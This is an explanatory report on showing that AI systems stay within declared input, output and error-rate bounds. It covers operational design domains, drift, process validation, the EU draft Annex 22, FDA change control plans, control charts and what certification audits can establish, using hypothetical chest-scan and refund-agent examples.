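# How to show that an AI system stays within its declared operating bounds

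## What a declared operating bound is and what has to be shown

A declared operating bound is a limit on an AI system's inputs, outputs or error rate that an organisation states in advance and that others can hold it to. A pump's maker likewise states a temperature range, and a thermometer shows whether the pump is within it. Limits on an AI system are harder to check, because the system's behaviour usually comes from training on data and its users often cannot tell at the time whether an output was right.

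Such limits can differ widely, as two invented examples show. A hospital uses a model to flag urgent chest scans as they arrive, so that a radiologist looks at them first. Its declared bounds are that it is used only for adult patients and with scanners on a fixed list, and that it misses at most 2% of urgent scans. An online shop uses a language-model agent for customer service that may refund at most $200 per order.

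A few lines of code can compare a refund with the limit before any money moves. No comparable check exists for the scan, because recognizing that the model missed an urgent scan requires knowing that the scan was urgent, which is what the hospital wanted the model to find out. The hospital may discover the miss when a radiologist reaches that scan in the ordinary queue or when the patient comes back sicker, or it may never discover it.

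### Why the code does not settle the matter

A reviewer who reads the line "if the amount exceeds 200, refuse" in a program knows what the rule does with $201 and every other amount, including those nobody will ever try. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. The 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines such a model as a function from inputs to outputs whose parameters come from the training process. The code that runs the function is mostly multiplication and addition, and whether the model reads chest scans or road signs depends largely on the parameters. These are often many millions of numbers, and a reviewer who looks through them won't find a written rule about lungs. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, which introduces the European Union's law on AI, states that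 it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a given decision.

A more fundamental difference is how the program's required behavior is specified. In conventional engineering, each component has a written functional specification. For a learned component, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification is the set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between training examples should get a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms satisfy this assumption poorly. The National Academies describe a classifier for bears and dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background to identify bears. Such a model can score well on photographs from the collection it was trained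 on and still mistake a dog in snow for a bear.

The missing specification is also hard to write down afterwards. No formula over pixel values expresses "this scan is urgent", so there is no specification against which to prove the scan model correct. Proofs are possible for narrower properties, but the National Academies conclude that verification of the rest has to rely on testing. Testers hope to establish generalisation, which means good performance on data that the model has not seen. EASA uses the term only when the unseen data come from the same distribution as the training data. Whether they do depends on the hospital and its patients, so testers cannot find out by inspecting the model.

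### Three kinds of bound, written as claims

Write x for an input, f for the system and f(x) for its output.

An **input bound** is a declared limit on the conditions in which the system may be used. It defines a set D, the domain, and the claim is that x lies in D. For the scan model, D contains every scan of an adult from a listed machine. Engineers call a full written description of the input bounds an operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from the car industry, where it covers conditions such as weather, geography, time of day and road type. EASA asks for a more detailed description that lists the operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and the dependencies between them.

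Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, put this in mathematical form. They start from the space X of all parameter values and add conditions R₁, …, Rᵣ that relate the parameters to each other. The domain is the part of X where every condition holds. The conditions matter because the permitted values of one parameter often depend on another, as an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. They are hard to write down, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular language for doing so, on the grounds that EASA requires these descriptions but gives developers no further guidance on producing them.

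Every promise about a system's outputs applies only when the inputs are within the input bound, and a user can break that bound, for instance by giving a child's scan to a model meant for adults. Conditions such as "good weather" are harder to check than age or scanner type, which can be read from a file. If a second learned model has to judge whether the conditions are met, the evidence that the system stays within its bounds must also account for that model's errors.

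Even a perfect check on D can let through unfamiliar inputs, because a written domain only approximates the real conditions. EASA distinguishes an outlier, which falls outside the range of some listed parameter, from a novelty, which is inside every listed range but would fall outside if one more parameter were listed. A scan of an adult with a new type of implant, taken on a listed machine, could be a novelty. It would pass the check even though the model may never have been trained on anything like it.

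Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), argue that people describe a domain in terms that matter to people, such as fog or rain, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers and may have difficulty with quite different things. They show a picture in which an object detector took street art on a building for a bus. They argue that tightening the human description risks false confidence, and that engineers would do better to probe the model for the domain in which it really works. Theirs is a position paper, and they say they are unsure how feasible this is. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the ODD from recorded operating data instead of expert judgement. That helps with relations between parameters that experts would miss, but it cannot supply a parameter that nobody recorded. Either way, showing that x lies in D establishes something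 about the conditions of use, but not that the output is right.

An **output bound** is a declared limit that every single output must respect. The claim reads: if the input x lies in the domain, then f(x) lies in the permitted set B(x). In symbols,

for every x in D, f(x) ∈ B(x).

A single exception makes the claim false. The permitted set B(x) depends on the input x. For example, the refund agent can pay back at most $200 per order, so if the shop has already refunded $150 on an order, B(x) contains only refunds up to $50. A check applied to each payment alone would pass two $150 refunds on the same order, which together exceed the limit. The input therefore has to include the order's refund history, and the check has to use it.

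One could write the scan model's duty in the same form, with B(x) containing only "flag" whenever x is urgent. But nobody can compute that set when the scan arrives, and no maker could honestly promise to stay inside it every time. The National Academies are blunt that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. So the maker declares a **rate bound**, a limit on how often outputs may be wrong: the probability of a violation is at most p, with confidence 1−α. In symbols,

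Pr( f(X) ∉ B(X) ) ≤ p, with confidence 1−α,

where X is an input drawn at random from those that the system meets in use. A violation is an event in operation that breaks a declared bound. For a rate bound the events to count are the single wrong outputs, here the missed urgent scans, and the declaration as a whole fails when they occur more often than p.

The error rate depends on which inputs are counted. Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 scans a week and 50 of them are urgent. A model that never flags anything is 95% accurate but misses every urgent scan. The declared 2% applies only to urgent scans, so it allows one miss a week on average.

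The confidence level describes the evidence, not the model. If α is 5%, a model whose true miss rate is above p has at most a one in twenty chance of passing the test. Testing more scans can support a lower p or a smaller α without any change to the model. The hospital's supplier declared "at most 2% missed" without specifying α, the period over which to count misses, or whether the figure must hold on each scanner or only on average.

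### Operational profile, ground truth and drift

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in real use. A rate bound has no definite meaning without one. Suppose 90% of the hospital's urgent scans come from new machines, on which the model misses 1%, and 10% come from an old machine, on which it misses 10%. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, just inside the bound. If a ward closes and the old machine's share rises to 20%, the miss rate becomes 2.8% and the declaration is false, even though the model hasn't changed and every scan is still inside the ODD.

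The National Academies explain that learning methods tend to achieve a low average error while performing worse on rare cases, which becomes a problem when those cases become common. Their example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used where the patients are mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

Counting errors requires the ground truth, the correct answer to compare each output with. For the refund, it is in the order database. For the scan, it arrives late, and later for misses than for false alarms. Radiologists open flagged scans at once, so they find false alarms within minutes, while unflagged scans wait. If the hospital divides the misses it has heard about by all the urgent scans it knows of, the miss rate will probably look too low, because undiscovered misses are absent from both numbers.

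Drift is a change over time in the inputs or in their relation to the correct answers. A new clinic that sends older patients changes the inputs. A new guideline on which findings count as urgent changes the relation, so an output that was correct for a scan in May can be wrong for the same scan in June. Comparing this month's scans with last year's can reveal the change in patients but not the change in guideline, which doesn't affect the images.

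In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates as well as to changes in operating context and data quality. For the purpose of evidence, an updated model is a new f, so old test results count only if there is an argument that they still apply. EASA's 2024 guidance avoids part of this difficulty by covering only models that the developer freezes at the time of approval. But the software around a frozen model can still change. A scanner update may alter the contrast of every image before the model receives it. If the shop's order system starts to pass amounts in another currency, a check against the number 200 still runs without an error but enforces a different limit.

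A language model normally produces text by drawing each next piece at random from a probability distribution, so the same complaint may lead the agent to offer $80 in one conversation and $250 in another. Passing a test once therefore checks only one of the possible outputs for that input. Christensen and colleagues allow for randomness by giving the function a second argument, f(x, ω), where ω stands for noise. An output bound then has to hold for every x in the domain and every ω, and the probability in a rate bound is taken over both.

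Some of this cannot be shown before deployment. For example, a detector for novel inputs is only as reliable as the assumption that the novel inputs in its test resemble future ones, and the National Academies find that nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

### Records of work and evidence of behaviour

A file that supports a declared bound usually contains process records and behaviour evidence. A process record, such as a review, test approval or training log, shows that somebody carried out a prescribed activity. Behaviour evidence consists of measurements or proofs about the system's outputs. A single test report can contain both, with a signature showing that the test took place under an approved plan and a count of the model's errors, such as 12 missed out of 800 urgent scans.

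Process records and evidence of behaviour are easy to confuse because assurance terms cover both. EASA defines "learning assurance" as planned and systematic actions that substantiate, at an adequate level of confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the result meets its requirements. The actions leave process records, but whether the result meets its requirements depends on how the model behaves. A model with a complete set of signatures can still miss one urgent scan in ten. The count is of little use without the records, though, because readers need them to find out which model version produced it and how the testers chose the 800 scans.

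Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it serves its intended use, which the National Academies describe as whether "the right system" was built. If the refund agent never exceeds $200 but pays $200 to anyone who complains, it passes verification against its declared bound and fails any sensible validation. Similarly, the scan model could stay under 2% because its definition of "urgent" leaves out a condition the hospital's doctors worry about. Evidence that a bound holds is verification, and the choice of bound has to be justified separately.

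"Validation" has other meanings in related fields. Machine-learning developers use the word for a step in which they tune a model on held-back data. The EU AI Act uses it similarly. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, describes validation data as data for evaluating and tuning a system and reserves "testing data" for the independent evaluation before release. Quality managers also speak of process validation, which concerns a production process rather than a single product.

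### Who declares, operates, audits and regulates

The AI Act also names the parties. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A notified body is an officially designated outside organisation that assesses whether a system conforms to the law. A market surveillance authority is the national regulator that monitors products once they are on sale. For the scan model, the company that sells it is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

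The provider is mainly responsible for declaring the bounds. For systems classed by law as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions for use to declare levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the instructions to state the intended purpose, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. Together, these requirements come close to a legal duty to state input bounds and a rate bound. Neither article sets a figure for accuracy or mentions a confidence level.

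The deployer has to keep the system within what the provider declared. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor operation and, where they control the input data, make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk, they must report it and suspend use. They must keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, though a missed scan can easily go unnoticed for longer than that. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk model, or sells it on under its own name, takes over the provider's obligations.

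Most of these duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reports that an amendment of July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the accuracy article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in already regulated products. These products include medical devices, so the later date most likely applies to the scan model. In aviation, the company seeking approval declares the domain and the authority reviews the evidence. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants early where the boundaries of the intended domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and how the operator will detect data drift after deployment.

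The refund agent would ordinarily fall outside the Act's high-risk class. A shop that builds its own agent sets the $200 limit, runs the system and checks the payments itself. These rules don't require anyone outside the shop to look at the results.

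## What quality management can establish for a process that keeps changing

Long before they used learned models, manufacturers had to deal with outputs that nobody could check. A company that sterilises surgical instruments can't test a sealed pack for germs without opening it, and an opened pack is no longer sterile. So the company tests the sterilising process, keeps the settings that passed, and trusts later packs because the process has stayed the same. How far this method works for a learned model depends on how much of the process its users can hold fixed.

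### Control of a fixed production line

On a production line, quality managers write a specification, keep conditions stable, measure samples and correct the process when the samples move away from the target. The Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF) was a voluntary group of medical-device regulators and companies. Its *Process Validation Guidance* (2004) gives the example of a machine that must cut wire to 100 cm, plus or minus 5 cm. Twelve wires picked at random measure between 96.4 and 103.4 cm, with an average of 99.99 cm and a standard deviation (σ) of 2.06 cm.

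All twelve wires pass, but the machine is not good enough. Engineers compare the width of the tolerance with the spread of the process in an index called Cp:

Cp = (upper limit − lower limit) / 6σ = 10 / (6 × 2.06) ≈ 0.81.

A value below 1 means the ordinary variation is wider than the tolerance. If the lengths follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 1.5% of wires will fall outside the limits, even though none in the sample did. A second index, Cpk, also accounts for an average that has moved off centre.

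Engineers who measure wire lengths can predict failures they haven't seen, because each length shows how close that wire came to the limit. Checking whether a model flagged an urgent scan gives only a pass or a fail, and a model that misses 5% of urgent scans would still get twelve in a row right more than half the time. GHTF warns that historical pass/fail data are usually inadequate for validating a process. The model's confidence score might provide the missing measurement, but only if low scores reliably go with errors, which somebody would have to establish first.

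Engineers correct a process mainly by controlling its inputs. GHTF describes a pump whose flow rate varies with wear, motor speed and the temperature of the fluid. Engineers find out which of these affect the flow rate most and set a tolerance for each, so the factory can reject a worn bearing. A hospital using an AI system that reads scans has less control over the inputs, because it can fix its scanners' settings but can't reject a patient whose disease looks unusual.

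### The rule for special processes

More than a million organisations use ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, according to *ISO 9001 Revision 2026*, a page from the certification company DQS. Clause 8.5.1(f) of the 2015 edition applies when an organisation cannot verify a process's output by later monitoring or measurement. The organisation must then validate the process, by showing that it can achieve the planned results, and revalidate it periodically.

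Manufacturers have traditionally called these special processes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dropped the name in 1996, according to BONEZONE's *Understanding Process Validation Requirements for Orthopedic Products* (2022), but its device rules continued to require validation wherever inspection and testing could not fully verify the result. MasterControl, which sells quality-management software, quotes the FDA's reply to a manufacturer that thought its in-process and final inspections made validation unnecessary. Because the manufacturer was not testing every device, the FDA told it to either validate the processes or test every device. By that reasoning, a shop that reviews one refund in fifty has not verified the other forty-nine.

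ISO (2026) announced a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September. According to Advisera's *ISO 9001:2015 vs. ISO 9001:2026*, it reorganises the wording of clause 8.5.1 but still requires validation and periodic revalidation where nobody can verify the output afterwards. Organisations that change their quality system must now also consider how they will monitor the change and review its results. DQS notes that the new edition has no separate requirement for AI, which ISO covers in another management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Makers of medical devices mostly work to a related standard, ISO 13485. The FDA has written the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 into US rules (Trevino, *The Standard You Stopped Reading In 1996 Just Rewrote Your 2030 Audit*), so a revision of ISO 9001 doesn't directly affect these makers.

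### Which outputs need a validated process

GHTF's guidance turns the rule into a decision tree. The manufacturer asks whether the output can be verified and, if so, whether verification alone removes unacceptable risk at a reasonable cost. If both answers are yes, the manufacturer verifies the output and controls the process in the ordinary way. Otherwise it validates the process, or redesigns the product or process until simple verification is good enough. GHTF lists sterilisation, heat treatment and plastic injection moulding as processes to validate. Verification may suffice for manual cutting or the visual inspection of circuit boards.

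Under the tree, the shop need not validate the language model for the refund limit, however often the model changes, because it can verify every refund before paying, at almost no cost. It still has to validate the checking software, because GHTF recommends validating the software in a process even where the output is verifiable. If the shop instead promised that refunds go only to customers with a genuine complaint, it would follow a different branch of the tree, because no field in the database could confirm that the promise was kept.

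A radiologist can verify the scan model's output, because reading a scan does not destroy it the way a sterility test destroys a pack. But to verify every output immediately, radiologists would have to read every scan as it arrived, and then the hospital would not need the model. The remaining options are validation and redesign. The hospital could, for example, redesign the process to guarantee that a radiologist reads every unflagged scan within four hours. A miss would then delay the reading by at most four hours, and the hospital could check that limit by timing each reading. The 2% bound would still need validation, though patients would depend on it less.

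### The three stages of qualification

GHTF defines process validation as establishing by objective evidence that a process consistently produces results that meet predetermined requirements. Validation has three stages, each with a written protocol and acceptance criteria.

Installation qualification establishes that the equipment and its surroundings match the approved specification, and it carries over to AI with little change. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) considers deep-learning models that inspect high-risk medical devices, such as stents and pacemakers, for defects. Its checks for this stage include the camera and graphics-processor models, driver versions, pixel-to-millimetre conversion and code version. A hospital would check the scanner software, image format and model version. GHTF says that relying solely on the equipment supplier's validation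 is usually insufficient, so the hospital could not simply file the supplier's report.

Operational qualification tests a process under its worst-case conditions and sets the limits within which it may run. A machine that heat-seals sterile packs might have settings for temperature, pressure and time. An engineer can test all eight combinations of the highest and lowest values, and argue that the settings in between are safe because seal strength changes gradually with them.

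A chest scan has no such settings. Engineers could list conditions such as an implant, a rotated patient or low exposure, but thirty yes-or-no conditions make more than a billion combinations, and the list would omit any condition nobody thought of. Engineers also cannot assume that a learned model behaves the same way on untested cases as on similar tested ones. GHTF mentions a milder form of the problem in ordinary manufacturing. The number of trials needed to map how the output depends on the inputs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and leaving out an important input can compromise the result.

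The worst cases for the refund agent come from customers, who choose its inputs and have a reason to look for the wording that gets them the most money. The $200 check is easier to qualify. Because it is a rule that testers can read, a short list of test cases is enough: amounts just below and just above the limit, an order with an earlier partial refund, a foreign currency, and two requests at the same moment.

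Performance qualification shows that the process gives acceptable results under normal conditions, over enough runs to reveal its usual variation. The hospital could run the scan model for some weeks without showing its flags to the radiologists, then compare the flags with what the radiologists found. This is good evidence because the scans come from the hospital's own patients.

However, it is evidence only about those weeks. A manufacturer can keep later production similar to the qualification runs by controlling the factors GHTF lists for this purpose, which include temperature, humidity, materials and staff training. A hospital can't control a flu epidemic or which clinics refer patients to it. GHTF claims that a validated process will consistently produce good output when people operate it within specified limits. For the scan model, those limits are the ODD, but new kinds of cases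 can still fall within it.

### When each update is a new process

GHTF lists events that may call for revalidation, including a change in the process, a negative trend in quality, a transfer to another facility and a new application. Often a manufacturer needs to repeat only part of the validation. If it replaces a sealing machine, for example, it repeats the installation stage and perhaps some of the performance runs, but most of the operational results still hold.

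Retraining can change every parameter in a model at once, and a new version that misses fewer scans overall may miss more from one old scanner. Nobody can know which old test results still hold without rerunning the tests. Zanon Diaz and colleagues therefore assume that manufacturers keep inspection models static in production and fully revalidate them after any retraining.

A test that allows no misses needs 149 urgent scans to show with 95% confidence that the model misses at most 2% of them, according to a formula that Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe as widely accepted. The hospital sees about 200 urgent scans a month, so it would need about three weeks to collect that many. A model that misses only 1% would pass this test just 22% of the time. Good models pass more often if the test allows a few misses, but such a test needs many more scans. If the supplier sent an update every month,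 each version would be replaced before the hospital had finished testing it this way. Using archived scans would shorten the wait, but they come from earlier patients, who may differ from current ones. And the more often developers test against the same archive, the more their choices become fitted to it.

Moving an AI system to a new site can be as serious as updating it, even when the model stays the same. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's article in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate deviations (departures from approved procedure) by risk. Quality staff approved each rating, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared the ratings by site and found that one site had never received a "high". The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging.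 When a deviation's description lacked words the model knew, such as "sterile", the model rated it low or medium, and some of those ratings should have been high. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. This is one consultant's report and gives no figures, but it shows how approving outputs one at a time can miss an error that is clearly visible in a few months of data.

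Sometimes the user does not know that the process has changed. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that the provider of a hosted language model can alter its parameters, standing instructions or safety layers on its own schedule. A factory has a similar problem when small changes in materials go unnoticed or seem unimportant at the time. GHTF's remedy is to revalidate at intervals, whether or not anyone has reported a change. The shop could do the same with its agent, but it would not know what happened between tests.

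### Control charts and declared limits

Between validations, manufacturers watch a process with control charts. They measure a small sample at regular intervals, plot the result over time, and draw limits that show how far it should vary if nothing has changed. A point outside the limits leads to an investigation. For a rate of errors, with a usual rate p̄ and n cases in each period, the customary limits lie three standard deviations from the usual rate:

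p̄ ± 3 × √( p̄(1 − p̄) / n ).

Suppose the scan model usually misses 1% of urgent scans and the hospital sees 200 of them a month. The standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 200), or about 0.70 percentage points, so the upper limit is 1% + 2.1% = 3.1%. The lower limit would be negative, so the chart has none. Seven misses in a month (3.5%) would trigger a signal, but five (2.5%) or six (3%) would not, even though both exceed the declared bound of 2%.

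Limits this wide keep staff from reacting to chance variation. If the true miss rate stays at 1%, about one month in nineteen will still have five or more misses, even though the model has not broken a bound on its long-run rate. The chart would raise a false signal only about once in nineteen years. But if the true rate rises to 2.5%, which does break the bound, the chart has only about a 24% chance of raising a signal each month, and the hospital would wait about four months on average for the first one. Alarms that combine evidence across months can detect small rises sooner.

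The control limits are calculated from the model's past performance, while the declared limit is a commitment about how it will perform. GHTF calls a process stable if its performance is consistent over time, and capable if its variation also fits safely within the specification. An example with 200 urgent scans a month and different usual miss rates shows the difference most clearly.

| Usual miss rate | Upper control limit | Smallest monthly count that raises a signal | Relation to the declared 2% |
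|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.1% | 3 misses (1.5%) | A signal can occur while the rate is inside the bound |
| 1% | 3.1% | 7 misses (3.5%) | Months at 2.5% or 3% raise no signal |
| 3% | 6.6% | 14 misses (7%) | The model breaks the bound permanently and stays "in control" |

When a supplier reports that a model is "in statistical control", it is saying only that the model's performance is steady. Because some misses are discovered late, the most recent part of the control chart tends to make performance look better than it is.

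### Freezing the model: the European draft for medicines

European regulators have proposed keeping the model itself fixed. In July 2025 they published a draft annex on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates. The draft is a detailed attempt to apply process validation to learned models, though it would not cover a hospital's scans or a shop's refunds.

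PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers critical applications, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are both static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. Large language models and other generative AI "should not be used in critical GMP applications". If they are used in non-critical applications, qualified staff must make sure that the outputs are suitable.

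For an admitted model, an expert in the manufacturing process describes the expected inputs, including rare variations, and approves the acceptance criteria before testing starts. Under these criteria, the model may not do worse than whatever did the job before it, and the criteria may differ between subgroups such as sites or types of equipment. Developers must not have had access to the test data, and the company records how often it has used the data. After release, the company evaluates whether to retest whenever the model, the system around it or the process changes, and it must fully justify a decision not to retest. It also monitors the model's performance and any drift in the inputs.

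Applying these conditions to the scan model would make the supplier's promise much less vague. The hospital would have a miss rate for each scanner, a sample large enough for statistical confidence and a reason to retest after a scanner update. The draft also needs the monitoring because patients can change even when the model is frozen. Determinism makes errors easier to reproduce but no rarer, since a deterministic model that misses a scan will miss the identical scan every time.

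The draft also sorts applications first by the type of model, whereas GHTF's tree starts with whether anyone can verify the output. In a critical use, the draft would therefore exclude a language model even if simple code could check every output against a hard limit.

Industry objected to the exclusion. ISPE (2025), the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, asked regulators to admit learning and probabilistic models where a company can justify them with a risk assessment. It argued that dividing uses into critical and non-critical is too crude because risk is a matter of degree, and that the draft does not explain what "direct impact" means. It also objected to the requirement that test data cover the "full sample space", since readers could take this to mean testing every possible input. This objection applies equally to the frozen models that the draft admits.

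Drapeau accepts the draft's controls as sound but argues that several of them don't fit language models. A company cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's account of its own reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the answer, and a high probability for a piece of text does not make the text true. He also objects to the requirement that performance be no worse than before, for a reason that applies to every kind of model. Most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people whose work they are automating. Drapeau would test a particular person with a particular version of a system on a defined task, much as drug makers run a sterile filling line with a growth medium in place of the product and judge the staff and the equipment together. The test could include planted errors, such as an invented reference, to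 see whether the reviewer notices them. The company would have to repeat it whenever the person's role, the version or the task changed.

EMA (2026) told industry representatives in February that the draft annex had drawn about 1,300 comments. It then held a workshop, with expert presentations on 30 June 2026 and a private meeting of the drafting group on 1 July. According to EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. The agency asked the experts how to validate adaptive models, what evidence would show that guardrails (controls placed around a model) are reliable, and whether some critical decisions should stay closed to such models regardless of guardrails. In February the agency expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but by June the expected date had moved to early 2027, according to the minutes from EMA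 (2026). Pharmaceutical Online reported in early November that the annex was still a consultation draft, so its exclusion of language models may change.

### Approving the changes in advance: the US plan for devices

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device that contains AI. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make and says how it will test each one. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Any other change falls under the ordinary rules, which may require a new review.

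The FDA's December 2024 final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI divides them into three parts. A description of modifications lists each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether every copy of the device will receive it. A modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and their acceptance criteria, and how the update will reach users. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

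The supplier of the scan model might declare that it will retrain the model on images from two additional scanner types. The protocol could require at least 600 new urgent scans, a minimum number from each scanner, and a test showing with 95% confidence that the model misses no more than 2% of urgent scans. The supplier would not release a version that failed. Extending the model to children would change its intended use and require a new submission.

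Every update is a new process, and the FDA cannot examine versions that do not exist yet, so it examines the procedure that will decide which of them go on sale. The evidence for a later version is only as good as that procedure, which can look strict and still let bad versions through. Suppose the supplier trains twenty candidates, all with a true miss rate just above the 2% limit, and tests each on fresh scans at 95% confidence. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A sound protocol therefore limits the number of attempts or makes the test stricter as that number grows.

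Small losses can also accumulate. If each update is allowed to be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, five updates can raise the miss rate from 1% to 2% without any of them failing its check. Comparing each candidate with the originally authorised version and with the declared limit prevents this.

Both approaches allow new versions. Under the European draft, the manufacturer decides after a change comes up whether to test again, and an inspector may later read its reasons. Under a US plan, the regulator sees the test before the manufacturer makes the change, which leaves less room to choose a convenient test. A plan can also provide for retraining when the patient population changes, but someone at the hospital or the supplier first has to notice the change.

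## What audits and certificates show, and how often audits miss violations

A retraining plan protects patients only if the supplier follows it, and the hospital that buys the scan model can't see whether it does. The hospital can ask for a certificate, which means that an auditor from another company inspected the supplier. The certificate's value depends on what the auditor examined and on how often auditors miss violations or leave them out of their reports.

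### A management-system audit, step by step

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run some part of its work, such as quality or developing AI. The companies that certify these systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard for certification bodies. Suppose the supplier of the scan model hires one of these companies.

In stage one the auditor checks whether the supplier is ready for stage two, mainly by reading documents. These include the supplier's policies, risk assessments, procedure for releasing a new version and internal audit results. If the release procedure gives nobody the power to stop a release, the supplier can correct that before the auditor returns.

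In stage two, the auditor visits and compares practice with the documents. The auditor might pick four of last year's twelve releases and ask for the test plan, results and signed approval for each. The auditor also interviews staff about what the files leave out. If an engineer doesn't know what should happen after a failed test, the auditor has found a problem, even if the written procedure is sound.

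A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls it major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. One missing signature would probably be minor. Failing to run the acceptance test for half a year would be major. Before the supplier can get a certificate, the certification body must verify the correction of any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept a plan to correct it. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify the supplier.

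The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns at least once each calendar year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the system, and does a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires.

An auditor sees a small part of what happened. Suppose 4% of the supplier's change records lack a required approval and the auditor draws 25 records at random. The chance of drawing no faulty records is 0.96²⁵, or about 36%. Many auditors instead use their judgement to choose records. This can find more faulty records than random sampling if they know where problems usually occur, but fewer if the supplier influences which records they choose.

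A management-system audit doesn't require anyone to run the model, and even a perfect sample of these records would show only that people approved the changes. To learn how many urgent scans the model misses, the auditor would have to check the count in a test report against the scans and the radiologists' findings.

### Certifying an organisation and certifying a product

Another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services. A product certifier attests that a product meets specified requirements, after an evaluation that may include laboratory tests, inspection and a design review. Some schemes also require the certifier to audit the factory or to buy samples from shops later. Such a certifier's safety mark on a kettle means that someone has evaluated that type of kettle.

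Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company with a certified management system may not put the certifier's mark on its product, or use the mark in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. The supplier can therefore tell the hospital that it has a certified management system, but it can't present the certificate as proof that the model misses at most 2% of urgent scans. For that proof, the hospital needs an evaluation of the model that specifies the version, the test scans and how the testers counted misses.

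### What the AI standards examine

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the general management-system standard for AI. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, and selects controls from an annex, giving reasons for any it leaves out. *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation from the British certification company BSI, describes the auditor's question as whether the organisation governs its development and use of AI responsibly. The standard sets no limit on error rates, so a supplier whose model misses one urgent scan in ten could hold the certificate as long as it sets objectives, measures its results and responds to them.

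ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. A competent auditor is more likely to notice that a test report makes no sense, but is still auditing the management system.

EN 18286:2026 is closer to the supplier's declared bounds. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, developed it at the European Commission's request to support Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO 9000, the general vocabulary standard for quality management, defines quality by the requirements of customers and other interested parties, whereas EN 18286 defines it as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*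 (2025), the draft of the standard, explains this as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The Act sets no figure for accuracy, so this definition doesn't supply one.

The standard requires evidence for each AI system. Naderi and colleagues explain that a provider can share documentation across its quality system, but requirements, verification, technical files and monitoring must refer to particular systems. A supplier with a chest-scan model and a fracture model could not cover both with one set of test results. The October 2025 draft also has separate clauses on changing AI systems, monitoring them after sale and reporting serious incidents.

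Naderi and colleagues state that EN 18286 is not a procedure for assessing a product's conformity. The technical rules for accuracy and robustness are in a separate draft, prEN 18229-2. Other drafts cover risk management, data, logging and cybersecurity.

| Basis of the certificate | What the assessor examines | What it can tell the hospital about the 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's system for governing AI | The supplier has a routine for setting and reviewing objectives |
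| EN 18286 | The quality system for a defined set of AI systems, with evidence for each | The supplier has a controlled way of testing and monitoring this model |
| Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 | The product, against specified requirements | The evaluated version met the limit, if the limit was among the requirements |

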